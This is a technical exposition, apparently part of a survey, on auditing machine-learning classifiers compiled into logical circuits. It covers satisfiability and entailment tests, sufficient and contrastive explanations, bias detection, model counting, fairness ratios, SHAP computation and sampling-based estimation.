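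Shi and colleagues converted the digit images for their neural networks to black and white, so their exact results do not cover greyscale images. They trained the networks with smooth activation functions, then replaced these with thresholds. This is fine if the developer deploys the converted network, but an auditor who converts someone else's network this way is examining a different model from the one deployed.

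Rounding the weights makes compilation easier but can also alter decisions. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons with 256 inputs to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, then compiled them at different levels of precision. Average accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding reduced accuracy only slightly, but the rounded neuron may not satisfy the same rules as the original. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network can lose a verified property when its weights are rounded.

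Rounding the starting probability in the pregnancy example from 87% to 90% changes no decision, because both values lie in the interval that Chan and Darwiche computed. More generally, if the original classifier is small enough to compile, an auditor can check whether rounding changes any decision by compiling both the original and the rounded classifier and testing them for equivalence. If the original is too large, the lender can deploy the rounded classifier, so that the audit covers the model that makes the decisions.

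## Consistency and entailment: whether a decision can occur and what guarantees it

The easiest question to answer about a compiled classifier is whether it can ever make a given decision. On a DNNF, an algorithm answers this by marking each gate as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, from the literals up to the output. Literals and the constant "true" are satisfiable, and the constant "false" is not. An OR gate is satisfiable if at least one of its inputs is, and an AND gate if all of its inputs are. The algorithm uses each connection once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the circuit.

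Only the rule for AND gates depends on decomposability. Suppose we want to know whether someone with neither a sufficient income nor a job can get a loan. Setting I and E to false in the loan classifier's CNF, (D or I) and (not-D or E) and (not-D or G), leaves

D and not-D and (not-D or G).

Each of the three parts is satisfiable by itself, so the algorithm would wrongly answer that such an applicant can get a loan. No such applicant can, because the first part requires a past default and the second requires a clean record. In the decomposable circuit, (not-D and I) or (D and E and G), the same two settings make both branches false, so the algorithm answers correctly.

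If the circuit is satisfiable, the algorithm can also produce an example applicant. It starts at the output, follows one satisfiable input of each OR gate and every input of each AND gate, and collects the literals it reaches. The auditor can then run the original model on this applicant, which confirms the finding even if the compiler has a bug. If the algorithm finds that no such applicant exists, the auditor has no similarly simple way to check the result.

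### Checking a rule

A rule about approved applicants fails if at least one of them breaks it. If the rule is a clause, the only way to break it is to make all its literals false, which fixes the values of a few features. Clausal entailment therefore takes one conditioning step and one consistency test:

$$f \models (\ell_1 \vee \dots \vee \ell_k)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad f\mid(\neg\ell_1,\dots,\neg\ell_k)\ \text{is inconsistent.}$$

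Suppose an auditor suspects that the loan classifier never approves a past defaulter outside the group. This means every approved applicant must satisfy the clause (not-D or G). To test this, the auditor sets D to true and G to false. The left branch of the circuit is then false because it requires not-D, and the right branch is false because it requires G. No satisfying input remains, so the suspicion is correct. With thirty features, the same test would cover about 268 million possible applicants with these two values in one pass over the circuit.

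Setting both D and G to true instead leaves E, so a past defaulter in the group can get a loan if they have a job. Together, the two tests prove that group membership decides some applications.

Some rules split into several clauses, which the auditor can test separately. For example, "everyone who gets a loan has a sufficient income (I), or has a job (E) and belongs to the group (G)" is equivalent to the two clauses (I or E) and (I or G). Other rules turn into exponentially many clauses, and for those it is better to compile the rule into a circuit and test whether the model's circuit entails it.

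Audemard and colleagues use consistency tests to find *mandatory* features, which every member of a class has, and *forbidden* features, which no member has. A feature is mandatory if setting it to false leaves no members in the class, and forbidden if setting it to true leaves none. In their fruit classifier, a round shape is mandatory for apples. No feature is mandatory for getting a loan in general, but every past defaulter who gets one has both a job and group membership.

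### From "can it approve?" to "does it always approve?"

A DNNF is much less useful for finding out what guarantees a loan. Suppose an applicant has a sufficient income and a job and belongs to the group. Fixing these three entries in the loan circuit leaves

not-D or D,

which is true for everyone, so the loan is certain. But an algorithm that looks for an OR input that is always true will not find one, since neither not-D nor D is. In this small circuit the answer is obvious. In a large DNNF, thousands of overlapping branches may cover different applicants, and checking that they leave nobody out is coNP-complete, even for DNFs.

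With a DNNF for the approvals, an auditor can therefore check efficiently whether an approval is possible and whether certain entries guarantee a refusal by ruling out every approval. The auditor cannot check efficiently whether a refusal is possible or whether certain entries guarantee an approval.

Determinism makes it easy to check whether a decision is guaranteed. We give each literal the value ½, because it is true on half of all inputs. We then multiply the values at AND gates, whose inputs share no features, and add them at OR gates, whose inputs are never true together. The result is the share of all inputs on which the circuit returns "yes", and approval is certain if the share is exactly 1. For the three entries above, it is ½ + ½ = 1. If we fix only the income and the job, the circuit becomes not-D or (D and G), with a share of ½ + ¼ = ¾, so these two entries do not guarantee a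 loan.

If the circuit is the non-deterministic version, with the redundant term (I and E and G), the shares for the same two entries would add up to ½ + ¼ + ½ = 1.25. Rounding can also cause mistakes. With 300 features, a single refused input lowers the share by $2^{-300}$, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic would round away, so a program should count with exact whole numbers.

### Finding a sufficient reason

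The implicant query tests whether a given set of entries guarantees a decision. An applicant who asks for an explanation usually wants the auditor to find such a set. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses the term *sufficient reason* only for sets that lose the guarantee if any entry is removed.

The greedy algorithm, which drops each entry that the others can do without, finds one in a single pass, because dropping further entries can never make a kept entry unnecessary. Take an applicant with a clean record, a sufficient income, a job and membership of the group:

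| Entry to drop | Entries still fixed | Share approved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past default | income, job, group | 1 | drop |
| Income | job, group | ¾ | keep |
| Job | income, group | ¾ | keep |
| Group | income, job | ¾ | keep |

The algorithm returns the income, the job and group membership. If it tries to drop the entries in the opposite order, it drops group membership and the job and returns the income and the clean record. Both are sufficient reasons for the same decision, but only one includes group membership. A lender could make its explanations look better by always trying to drop protected features first.

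Huang, Izza and colleagues proved in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (2021) that this algorithm runs in polynomial time on any language that supports conditioning, consistency and validity. Such languages include d-DNNF and OBDD. Audemard and colleagues had given a stricter condition that included forgetting, because their circuits contain intermediate variables as well as features.

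For a refusal, the algorithm only has to check that no approval remains, so a DNNF for the approvals is enough. If an applicant has a sufficient income, a job and a past default, and is outside the group, the algorithm can drop the income and the job, but not the default or the group status. The default and the group status together form the only sufficient reason for the refusal. Darwiche and Hirth use the word "because" only when there is a single sufficient reason, as in "the bank declined the application because the applicant has a past default and is outside the group".

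Huang and colleagues show that a separate DNNF for each class is sufficient for more than two classes, if every input belongs to exactly one class. A set of input entries guarantees a class if fixing them makes every other class impossible, so consistency tests alone can check the guarantee.

### What would have to change

A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of entries that can be changed to get a different decision. To test a set, one fixes all the other entries and checks whether the opposite decision is possible. The same greedy algorithm then shrinks the set.

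The approved applicant above has three contrastive explanations: the income alone, the default together with the job, and the default together with the group. Changing only the default is not enough, because the job and group membership would still secure the loan. Every contrastive explanation overlaps with every sufficient reason, since changing only entries outside a sufficient reason cannot affect the decision. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every sufficient reason, and vice versa.

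When features have more than two values, a contrastive explanation is less informative. Darwiche describes a decision tree that uses diabetes, weight and blood type to predict whether patients are susceptible to a disease. Lara has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, and the tree predicts "yes" for her. Weight and blood type together are a contrastive explanation, but only three of the six ways to change both lead to "no". If Lara were underweight, the answer would change with blood type O but not with type AB.

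Darwiche solves this by allowing explanations to mention sets of values. One such explanation is the condition that Lara is overweight or has a blood type other than O. Any change to her weight and blood type that breaks this condition changes the answer.

Sets of values also make sufficient reasons more general. In Darwiche's decision tree on age and body mass index, a person aged 42 with an index of 28 gets a "yes". The ordinary explanation is that the age is at least 40 and the index is between 27 and 30, which only repeats the intervals the person's values fall in. With sets of values, there are two explanations: an age of at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or an age of at least 40 with an index of at least 25.

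An applicant may also want a particular outcome rather than just a different one. Suppose a bank can grant a large loan, grant a small loan or decline, and an applicant who was granted a small loan wants a large one. A change that merely alters the decision could lead the bank to decline. Darwiche merges "small loan" and "decline" into one class before looking for contrastive explanations, so leaving the class always means getting the large loan.

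### One explanation, the smallest, or all of them

Finding one explanation is much easier than finding the smallest or listing them all. The table below applies to d-DNNFs except where it mentions decision trees.

| Task | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Find one | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Find a smallest one | NP-hard, even for decision trees | polynomial time |
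| List all | no efficient method known, even for decision trees | efficient for decision trees; one SAT call each for d-DNNFs |

Barceló and colleagues showed that finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard for decision trees. Decision trees are a special case of d-DNNFs, so compiling a classifier into a d-DNNF does not remove this difficulty.

A smallest contrastive explanation is easier to find than a smallest sufficient reason because a single input with the opposite decision proves that a change works. For a sufficient reason, one has to choose the entries and also rule out every exception.

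Listing explanations can take a long time because there are so many, so a fair standard is time polynomial in the size of the circuit and the length of the list. In a decision tree, each leaf with the opposite decision gives a set of entries that the applicant would have to change to reach it. The minimal sets are the contrastive explanations, so there are at most as many contrastive explanations as leaves with the opposite decision. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) also gives this bound.

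Listing the sufficient reasons then means finding all minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation. Whether this can be done efficiently for arbitrary collections of sets is a long-standing open question. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (De Colnet and Marquis, 2023) shows that an efficient method for listing the sufficient reasons of decision trees or OBDDs would settle it.

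Surprisingly, it is easier to list all the minimal combinations of entries that guarantee approval than to list only those that fit a given applicant. The loan classifier has three: a clean record with an income; a default with a job and group membership; and an income with a job and group membership. De Colnet and Marquis give an algorithm that finds $k$ such combinations in time polynomial in $k$ and the size of the circuit. It works on *decision-DNNFs*, which are d-DNNFs whose OR gates each branch on a single feature. The algorithm is not much help with an individual applicant, because it may produce a huge number of combinations that do not fit that applicant.

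An OBDD makes it easy to find some combination of feature values that guarantees a "yes." *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) finds one by following a shortest path to a "yes" leaf and then dropping unnecessary entries. But an auditor may want a combination that uses only certain features, such as those applicants can control. De Colnet and Marquis show that finding even one minimal explanation restricted to chosen features is NP-hard for OBDDs and decision trees.

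Huang and colleagues use a SAT solver to list both kinds of explanation for an individual decision. The solver returns a set of entries that the explanations found so far do not rule out. If the set guarantees the decision, the greedy algorithm shrinks it to a new sufficient reason. If not, changing the entries outside the set can alter the decision, and the algorithm shrinks those entries to a new contrastive explanation. Each explanation takes one call to the solver, and that call could in principle take exponential time.

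In Huang and colleagues' experiments on 11 datasets, listing all explanations for one input never took more than 0.2 seconds on a d-DNNF or 0.02 seconds on an SDD. The largest d-DNNF had only 484 nodes, and the one for a dataset with 4,702 features had only 22. All the circuits were compiled from decision trees, which are easy to compile. The results are good evidence that the method works on small circuits, but not that it works on circuits with hundreds of thousands of nodes.

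### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as ethnicity or gender, would alter it. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. To test one decision for bias with respect to a single yes/no feature, one can change the feature and run the classifier again, without compiling it. Testing the whole classifier is harder because a biased decision may concern an applicant nobody has tested.

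Darwiche and Hirth show that a decision is biased exactly when all its sufficient reasons contain a protected feature, and that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains one. If only some of a decision's sufficient reasons contain a protected feature, the decision is therefore unbiased but the classifier is biased.

For example, the approved applicant above has an income and a clean record that guarantee the loan regardless of group membership, so the decision is unbiased. But the applicant's income, job and group membership together are also a sufficient reason for approval. Because this reason is minimal, the income and job alone don't guarantee the loan. The bank would therefore refuse at least one possible applicant who has that income and job but is outside the group, and would approve the same person as a member.

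Darwiche and Hirth's case study is a college admissions classifier whose protected feature is coming from a rich hometown. It admits first-time applicants who passed the entrance exam and have good grades or work experience. Repeat applicants who passed the exam get in if they come from a rich hometown. Anyone from a rich hometown with both good grades and work experience also gets in, even without passing the exam.

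Scott, Robin and April all passed the exam and have good grades and work experience, and the classifier admits all three:

| Applicant | First application | Rich hometown | Sufficient reasons | Reasons that include the hometown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | no | yes | 4 | 4 | biased |
| Robin | yes | yes | 5 | 3 | unbiased |
| April | yes | no | 2 | 0 | unbiased |

Scott would be refused if he came from a different hometown. Robin would be admitted from any hometown, but three of the reasons for Robin's admission include hometown, which proves that the classifier is biased. The reasons for April's decision do not reveal this bias. The reasons for a few decisions can therefore prove bias but not rule it out. To rule it out, an auditor can fix hometown, the protected feature, to each of its values and test whether the resulting circuits are equivalent.

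An auditor doesn't have to list the sufficient reasons to use these results. Darwiche and Hirth combine them into a single circuit, the *complete reason*, which they compute from a decision-DNNF in linear time. At each OR gate that branches on a feature, they add the AND of the two branches without that feature. For the loan classifier this gives

(not-D and I) or (D and E and G) or (I and E and G).

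They then replace every literal that does not match the applicant with "false". For the approved applicant, D becomes false, which leaves

(not-D and I) or (I and E and G).

These are the applicant's two sufficient reasons. In larger circuits, the added AND gates may combine parts that share features, which would normally make the consistency test unreliable. The test remains reliable here because each feature occurs only with the applicant's own value, so no part can require a value that another part excludes.

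The test for bias is to replace all unprotected literals with "true". The decision is unbiased if the result is always true, as it is here because of the first branch. The test takes linear time even if there are exponentially many sufficient reasons.

The definition covers only features that the auditor has marked as protected. A classifier without an input for ethnicity cannot be biased with respect to ethnicity under this definition, even if it uses postcodes as a substitute. Darwiche and Hirth mention postcodes as a feature that one might protect, but then a decision that depends on location for a legitimate reason also counts as biased. The definition also does not measure how many people are affected, which requires counting.

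### How many changes it takes

The *robustness* of a decision is the smallest number of feature changes that would alter it, which is also the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. For a refusal, one can compute it on a DNNF for the approvals. A literal has the value 0 if it matches the applicant and 1 if it does not. An AND gate adds the values of its inputs, and an OR gate takes the lowest. For the declined applicant with an income, a default and a job, both branches of the loan circuit have the value 1, because the left requires only a change to a clean record and the right only a change to group membership. The robustness is therefore 1. For an approval, the same calculation requires a circuit for the refusals.

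Ji and Darwiche compute robustness from the complete reason instead. Every literal costs 1. An AND gate takes the lowest cost, because breaking one input is enough, and an OR gate adds the costs, because one has to break them all. On the approved applicant's complete reason, (not-D and I) or (I and E and G), this gives 1 + 1 = 2. The correct answer is 1, since losing the income is enough for a refusal. The mistake arises because I occurs in both branches and the algorithm counts it twice. The equivalent circuit

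I and (not-D or (E and G))

gives the right answer. The method therefore requires that the inputs of every OR gate share no features, and Ji and Darwiche compile random forests into decision graphs from which they can obtain complete reasons of this form.

In theory, explaining a forest becomes much harder as the number of trees grows. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* considers majority votes among OBDDs with the same variable order. For any fixed number of OBDDs, one can combine them into a single OBDD in polynomial time and find explanations from it. But the polynomial's exponent grows with the number of OBDDs, so this guarantee helps little for a forest of 100 trees.

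Ji and Darwiche tested their method on forests for 19 datasets and explained up to 100 decisions for each. Some of the averages per decision are:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Sufficient reasons | Time to list them | Robustness | Time to find all shortest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 1.09 | 0.0001 s | 1.00 | 0.009 s |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 3.50 | 0.03 s | 1.25 | 0.19 s |
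| appendicitis | 7 | 100 | 6.44 | 0.01 s | 1.88 | 1.93 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 40.33 | 1.30 s | 1.41 | 3.73 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 761 | 77.25 s | 1.73 | 0.16 s |

These times exclude compilation, which took almost an hour per class for wine-recog. The forest for ionosphere has the fewest trees in the table but by far the most sufficient reasons, probably because it has the most features. Finding all the shortest changes took less than four seconds on average for every dataset, and for ionosphere it was much faster than listing all the reasons.

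The average robustness was below two for all 19 datasets, so changing one or two features is usually enough to alter a decision. However, robustness measures how many features change, not how much they change. Moving a blood value from the lowest interval to the highest counts as one change, as does moving it just across a threshold. To find out whether a decision is sensitive to small measurement errors, an auditor would have to restrict the changes to neighbouring intervals.

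## Counting: rates, disparities and feature attributions

One biased decision proves that a classifier is biased, but a regulator will usually also want to know how many people the bias affects, which an auditor has to find by counting. Counting is #P-complete on a CNF. OpenAI's 2026 algorithm takes less than exponential time, but it works only for CNFs with short clauses and is far too slow to use. Counting on a d-DNNF takes one pass through the circuit.

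### Counting satisfying inputs

The algorithm comes from Darwiche's *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models*. Like the earlier test of whether a decision is guaranteed, it multiplies values at AND gates and adds them at OR gates. But each literal gets 1 instead of ½, or 0 if the auditor has fixed its feature to the opposite value.

On the loan circuit, (not-D and I) or (D and E and G), this gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is too low. The left branch lacks E and G, so it covers four inputs, and the right branch lacks I, so it covers two. To correct the count, the algorithm doubles a branch's count for each feature it lacks, which has the same effect as making the circuit smooth. The total is 4 + 2 = 6 of the 16 possible inputs.

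Fixing G gives the count for each group. If G is true, the circuit becomes (not-D and I) or (D and E). Each branch covers two of the eight combinations of the other features, so four of the eight lead to a loan. If G is false, only (not-D and I) remains, and two of the eight lead to a loan.

An auditor could repeat this for every feature, but Darwiche shows that a second pass, from the output back to the literals, gives all these counts at once. The total count is a polynomial in the values of the literals, and no literal occurs in it with a power above one. Its derivative with respect to a literal's value is therefore the number of satisfying inputs that contain the literal. For the loan classifier, the two passes give:

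| Feature | Approved if true (of 8) | Approved if false (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient income | 5 | 1 |
| Past default | 2 | 4 |
| Job | 4 | 2 |
| Group membership | 4 | 2 |

With 200 features, two passes replace 400 separate counts.

Fixing a second feature helps locate a disparity. Among applicants with a job, the classifier grants a loan for three of four feature combinations inside the group and one of four outside it. Among applicants without a job, it grants a loan for one of four in both cases, so it favours group members only if they have a job.

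Audemard and colleagues use ratios of counts to describe classes. One is the frequency of a feature in a class. For example, five of the six approved combinations include a sufficient income. Another is the overlap between two classes, which is the number of inputs in both divided by the number in at least one. In their fruit classifier, the overlap is 1/5 for bananas and grapefruits and zero for apples and grapefruits. Someone who expects grapefruits to be more similar to apples than to bananas might suspect a fault. Both ratios take polynomial time to compute in any language that supports conditioning and counting.

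The counts also let an auditor draw satisfying inputs at random. Starting from the output, the auditor picks one branch of each OR gate with probability proportional to that branch's count, so the left branch of the loan circuit is picked with probability 4/6. If a classifier breaks a rule on a million inputs, the auditor can examine a random sample of the violations.

### Double counting

The algorithm needs a deterministic circuit to guarantee a correct count. If the loan circuit includes the redundant term (I and E and G), the algorithm counts two inputs twice and returns 8 instead of 6. This error is easy to miss because 8 does not exceed 16, the number of possible inputs.

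Both extra inputs belong to members of the group, so the count inside the group rises from four to six while the count outside stays at two. The classifier then seems to approve three times as many combinations inside the group as outside, when it actually approves twice as many. On a DNNF without determinism, the algorithm still gives an upper bound on the count, but comparing two upper bounds gives little information about a disparity.

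### From counts to approval rates

To get the approval rate in a population with independent features, one gives each literal its probability instead of 1. Suppose that 60% of applicants have a sufficient income, 20% have a past default, 70% have a job and 10% belong to the group. The approval rate is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.494.

Missing features need no correction, because the probabilities of "true" and "false" add up to 1. Fixing G gives an approval rate of 62% for members and 48% for everyone else.

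But features are rarely independent. Suppose that only 30% of members have a sufficient income and 50% have a job, while the figures for other applicants are still 60% and 70%. The rate for members falls to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34:

| Population | Members | Others | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally common | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Independent features | 62% | 48% | 0.77 |
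| Income and job depend on group | 34% | 48% | 0.71 |

In the last population, members do worse than others, although the classifier never treats a member worse than an otherwise identical non-member.

This population is still easy to handle because income, job and default are independent within each group, so the auditor can run the algorithm once per group. In reality, income also depends on having a job, which depends on age, and so on. A Bayesian network can describe such a population, but in a large network even the share of people with one particular feature can be #P-hard to compute. The approval rate can therefore be hard to compute even for a classifier that approves exactly the people with that feature, whose circuit is a single literal.

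The auditor then has to compile the population together with the classifier. To see how, let J₁ be a random variable that is true with probability 0.5, and J₀ one that is true with probability 0.7. Members have a job if J₁ is true, and others have one if J₀ is true:

E ⇔ (G and J₁) or (not-G and J₀).

The probabilities now belong to independent variables, and a logical rule describes the dependence. But substituting this rule for E in the right branch of the loan circuit gives

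D and ((G and J₁) or (not-G and J₀)) and G,

which is not decomposable, because two inputs of the AND gate contain G. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.68 × 0.1 = 0.0136, when the correct value is 0.01. A compiler has to simplify the branch to (D and G and J₁) first. In a population with many dependencies, this step can make the circuit far larger than the classifier's own. Compiling the population separately helps only if the two circuits are easy to join, for example because they follow the same variable tree.

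If a dataset of past applicants can stand in for the population, none of this is necessary. The auditor can run the classifier on every record and average the outputs. The result covers only the feature combinations that occur in the data.

### Fairness measures

Many measures of group fairness compare two such rates. *Statistical parity* uses their difference, and *disparate impact* uses their ratio. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The loan classifier falls below 0.8 in all three populations above, but the disadvantaged group is not always the same. A fairness result therefore depends on the population as well as the classifier.

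FairSquare, the verifier in *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), takes a decision-making program and a population model as input. It proved or disproved group fairness for classifiers trained on real-world datasets. These included decision trees, linear support vector machines (which compare a weighted sum with a threshold) and simple neural networks with ReLU neurons. FairSquare uses a solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic, and does not compile the classifier.

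*Justicia*, by Ghosh, Basu and Meel, uses stochastic SAT, a version of SAT in which some variables take random values with known probabilities. The solver sets the other variables to maximise the probability that the formula is true. If the solver sets the protected features and the rest are random, the result is the approval rate of the most favoured group. This is useful because ten protected yes/no features define 1,024 groups. If all features are independent, an OBDD that tests the protected features first also makes the most favoured group easy to find. The auditor computes the approval rate once for each node that comes directly after the protected features and takes the highest.

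A classifier can approve two groups at the same rate and still depend on group membership. Suppose it approves members who have a job and non-members who don't. If half of each group has a job, both approval rates are 50%, but changing any applicant's membership would reverse the decision. To measure this effect, one can fix G to true in one copy of the circuit and to false in another, then count the inputs on which the copies disagree. For the loan classifier, they disagree on two of eight combinations. If the copies are OBDDs with the same variable order, the count can be computed in polynomial time.

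### Shapley values

Shapley values measure how much each feature contributed to a single decision. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a profit among players who earned it together. In the version known as SHAP, the players are an applicant's feature values. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the expected decision if the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others follow the population. With $n$ features in a set $X$, the score of feature $x$ is

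$$\varphi_x=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{x\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{x\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The score of feature $x$ is the change in approval probability when $x$ is revealed, averaged over all orders in which the applicant's features can be revealed. The scores of all features add up to the applicant's decision minus the average decision.

The next table gives the scores for two applicants from the previous section, assuming all 16 combinations are equally common. Both have an income and a job. The approved applicant has a clean record and belongs to the group, while the declined one has a past default and is outside the group.

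| Feature | Approved applicant | Declined applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.375 | +0.125 |
| Default status | +0.083 | −0.292 |
| Job | +0.083 | +0.083 |
| Group status | +0.083 | −0.292 |
| Total | +0.625 | −0.375 |

For the declined applicant, the default and the group status have the only two negative scores, and together they form the only sufficient reason for the refusal. The approved applicant's scores are harder to interpret, because group membership has a positive score even though this applicant would get the loan without it. The score averages over situations in which the applicant's other features are unknown, and membership helps in some of those. A positive score for a protected feature therefore doesn't prove that the decision depended on it.

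The formula sums over $2^{n-1}$ sets. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that avoids enumerating them on decomposable, deterministic circuits. Each gate has a list of numbers, one for each possible size of $S$. Entry $k$ is the sum of the gate's expected values over all ways of choosing $k$ features to fix.

To compute the approved applicant's score for group membership, the algorithm starts with the branch (D and E), the only one through which membership matters. The list for D is (½, 0), because D is true half the time if left random and false if fixed to the applicant's value. The list for E is (½, 1). At an AND gate, the algorithm multiplies lists like polynomials, which gives (¼, ½, 0). Income is missing from this branch, so the algorithm includes it with the list (1, 1), which gives (¼, ¾, ½, 0). The Shapley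 weights for sets of size 0 to 3 are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so the weighted sum is 1/6. Knowing that the applicant is a member raises the probability of membership from ½ to 1, so the algorithm multiplies the sum by the difference, ½, and gets 1/12, or 0.083.

At an OR gate, the algorithm corrects the lists for missing features and then adds them. The total number of arithmetic operations is proportional to the circuit size times $n^2$. Arenas and colleagues extend the method to features with more than two values. They mention that Bertossi and León used the method to explain a binary neural network after compiling the network into a circuit.

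Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove more generally that when features are independent, computing SHAP scores and computing the model's average output are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. One direction is simple. The scores add up to the decision minus the average, so the average can be calculated from them.

The other direction uses a population in which each feature independently takes the applicant's value with probability $z/(1+z)$ and otherwise follows the original population. The features are still independent, so by assumption the average output is easy to compute. This average combines sets $S$ of all sizes, and a larger $z$ gives more weight to larger sets. Computing it for enough values of $z$ gives a system of linear equations, whose solution is the total for each size. The SHAP scores follow from these totals.

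SHAP scores are therefore easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and d-DNNFs. They are #P-hard for DNFs, CNFs and even logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use. Van den Broeck and colleagues also list random forests as easy, but this is true only if the forest averages its trees' outputs. The average output of such a forest is the mean of its trees' average outputs, so each tree can be handled separately. If the forest takes a majority vote, the auditor needs to know how often the trees agree, which is hard to compute. An auditor should therefore check whether a SHAP tool explains the forest's average score or its final decision.

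Correlated features make SHAP scores much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a naive Bayes population, in which all other features are independent once one particular feature is known. Even if the model simply returns the value of that feature, deciding whether a SHAP score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. On a dataset of past applicants, computing SHAP scores is #P-hard, although computing the approval rate takes only one pass through the records. TreeSHAP is a popular algorithm for decision trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the problem it is meant to solve is #P-hard, so no correction could make it both exact and fast in all cases unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes provable bounds on the exact SHAP scores of neural networks.

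### Estimating rates by sampling

If a classifier is too hard to compile, an auditor can approximate its circuit, or estimate rates from random inputs without one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the approval rate among $k$ independent random applicants differs from the true rate by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2k\epsilon^2}$. A sample of 18,445 applicants is therefore enough for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features or the size of the model.

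Sampling also works well with correlated features. Even when computing exact rates under a Bayesian network is #P-hard, it is easy to sample from the network by drawing each feature after the ones it depends on. Sampling can estimate SHAP scores for independent features too, by drawing random orders of the features. This takes about four times as many draws as estimating a rate to the same margin of error, because each draw gives −1, 0 or 1 instead of 0 or 1.

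Comparing groups requires more precision. Suppose the auditor draws 18,445 members and as many non-members from the population with independent features, and the estimates are exactly right, at 62% and 48%. With a margin of 0.01 on each, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.47/0.63 ≈ 0.746 to 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.803, so the auditor can't tell whether the classifier passes the 0.8 test. Halving the margin would settle the question but requires 73,778 applicants per group. The verifier in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) uses a similar method, with rules for turning bounds on single averages into bounds on their ratio, and its conclusions hold with high probability.

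Sampling works poorly for very rare events. If a classifier makes a certain mistake on one applicant in a million, a sample of 18,445 has less than a 2% chance of containing even one case. Estimating the frequency of the mistake to within 10% of its true value would take a sample of several hundred million applicants. A d-DNNF gives the exact frequency, however small.

### Approximate counting on a DNNF

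A DNNF can be much smaller than any equivalent d-DNNF, but counting on it exactly is #P-complete. In 1983, Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a way to approximate the count for DNFs. Their method picks a term with probability proportional to the number of inputs it covers, draws a random input that satisfies the term, and accepts the input only if no earlier term covers it. In the loan formula with the redundant third term, the terms cover 4, 2 and 2 inputs, or 8 in total with repetitions. The method never accepts inputs drawn from the third term, so it accepts 6/8 of all draws on average, which gives the correct count of 8 × 6/8 = 6. With $m$ terms, it accepts at least one draw in $m$ on average, so it works even if satisfying inputs are extremely rare.

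In a DNNF with many layers, the same idea is harder to apply, and for decades the best known method took quasipolynomial time. *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (Meel and de Colnet, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time method. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its estimate is within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon$ of the true count, and it runs in time polynomial in the circuit size, $1/\epsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

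The algorithm works from the literals up and keeps an estimated count and several sets of sample inputs for each gate. At an AND gate, it combines samples from the two parts. At an OR gate, it discards a sample from one branch if the sample also satisfies an earlier branch, as in Karp and Luby's method. It also discards samples at random to keep the sets small. Because several gates can reuse the same samples, the samples are not independent, and much of the proof shows that this dependence does little harm to the estimates.

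The circuit must first be made smooth and then rearranged so that its depth is at most about $3\log n$, which can square its size. The bound on the remaining running time is proportional to $n^{15}s^{14}\epsilon^{-4}\log(1/\delta)$, where $s$ is the size of the rearranged circuit. For 30 features and a size of 1,000, $n^{15}s^{14}$ alone is about $10^{64}$. An actual program might need far fewer steps, but the theorem does not guarantee an answer in any reasonable time. The bound is smaller for FBDDs with added OR gates, which lie between OBDDs and DNNFs in generality. *An FPRAS for Model Counting for Non-Deterministic Read-Once Branching Programs* (Meel and de Colnet, 2024) proves a bound for them that grows with $n^5$ and slightly faster than the sixth power of the size.

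The guarantee also covers only the decision that the DNNF represents. If a classifier approves all but one in a billion inputs, an estimate of the number of approvals to within 1% gives almost no information about the number of refusals. A similar guarantee for refusals would reveal whether there are any, and deciding that is NP-complete for a DNNF.

Differences between counts cause a similar problem. If two rates are close to 50% and each estimate may be off by 1% of its value, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is too small to detect reliably. SHAP scores are averages of such differences. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method approximates them with a small relative error for DNFs, even if every term has at most two features and no negations. For DNFs without negations, no efficient method can even reliably determine which of two features has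 the higher score. Since every DNF is a DNNF, both results also apply to DNNFs.

### Easy counts without a small circuit

*The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* describes a function whose satisfying inputs are easy to count but which has no small d-DNNF. An input satisfies the function if it satisfies every rule in a set, where each rule requires an odd number of certain features to be true. These rules are linear equations modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can be used to find how many of them are independent. If the rules don't contradict each other, each independent rule halves the number of satisfying inputs. The same method works after an auditor fixes the values of some features.

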